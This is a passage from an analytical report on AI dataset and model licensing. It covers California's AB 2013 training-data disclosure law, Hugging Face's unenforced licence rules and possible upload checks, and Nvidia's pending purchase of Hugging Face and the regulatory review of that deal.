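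A model card alone would satisfy AB 2013 only if it counted as documentation on the developer's own website. The law names no agency to check developers' training data summaries against the data and sets no specific penalty for a false summary. Enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair competition.

### Hugging Face's rules and its sale to Nvidia

Hugging Face could correct some of these faults more easily than a regulator could, because every upload passes through its software. Jewitt and colleagues report that the site's licence policy calls for a LICENSE file but that the site does not enforce this. The site also does not check whether the uploader owns the material.

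The site could easily supply the missing text. When an uploader selects MIT, it could ask for the copyright holder's name and add the standard file. The share of datasets with complete paperwork would soon rise far above 2.3%. But false labels would get the same official-looking text as true ones, so the site would also need to ask where the material came from. For a derivative, it could compare the new licence with those of the declared base model and datasets, and warn the uploader about a conflict. That check would catch careless relabelling but miss conflicts with any source the uploader left out.

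A new owner may soon decide whether Hugging Face adds such checks. On September 3, 2026, Huang announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion (*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). The companies expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 (Fortune, 2026). The US Justice Department has since asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026).

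Nvidia does not yet own the Hugging Face hub. On December 4, the sale still needed regulators' approval, EconoTimes reported in *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Huang has promised that the hub will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia's chips. DW quotes a similar pledge to keep the platform neutral. Huang also mentioned improvements to safety and model evaluation, but announced no plan to verify licences, base models or training data.

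Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. If its purchase of Hugging Face goes through, any new rule about what uploaders must prove in a card will apply to Nvidia's own uploads.
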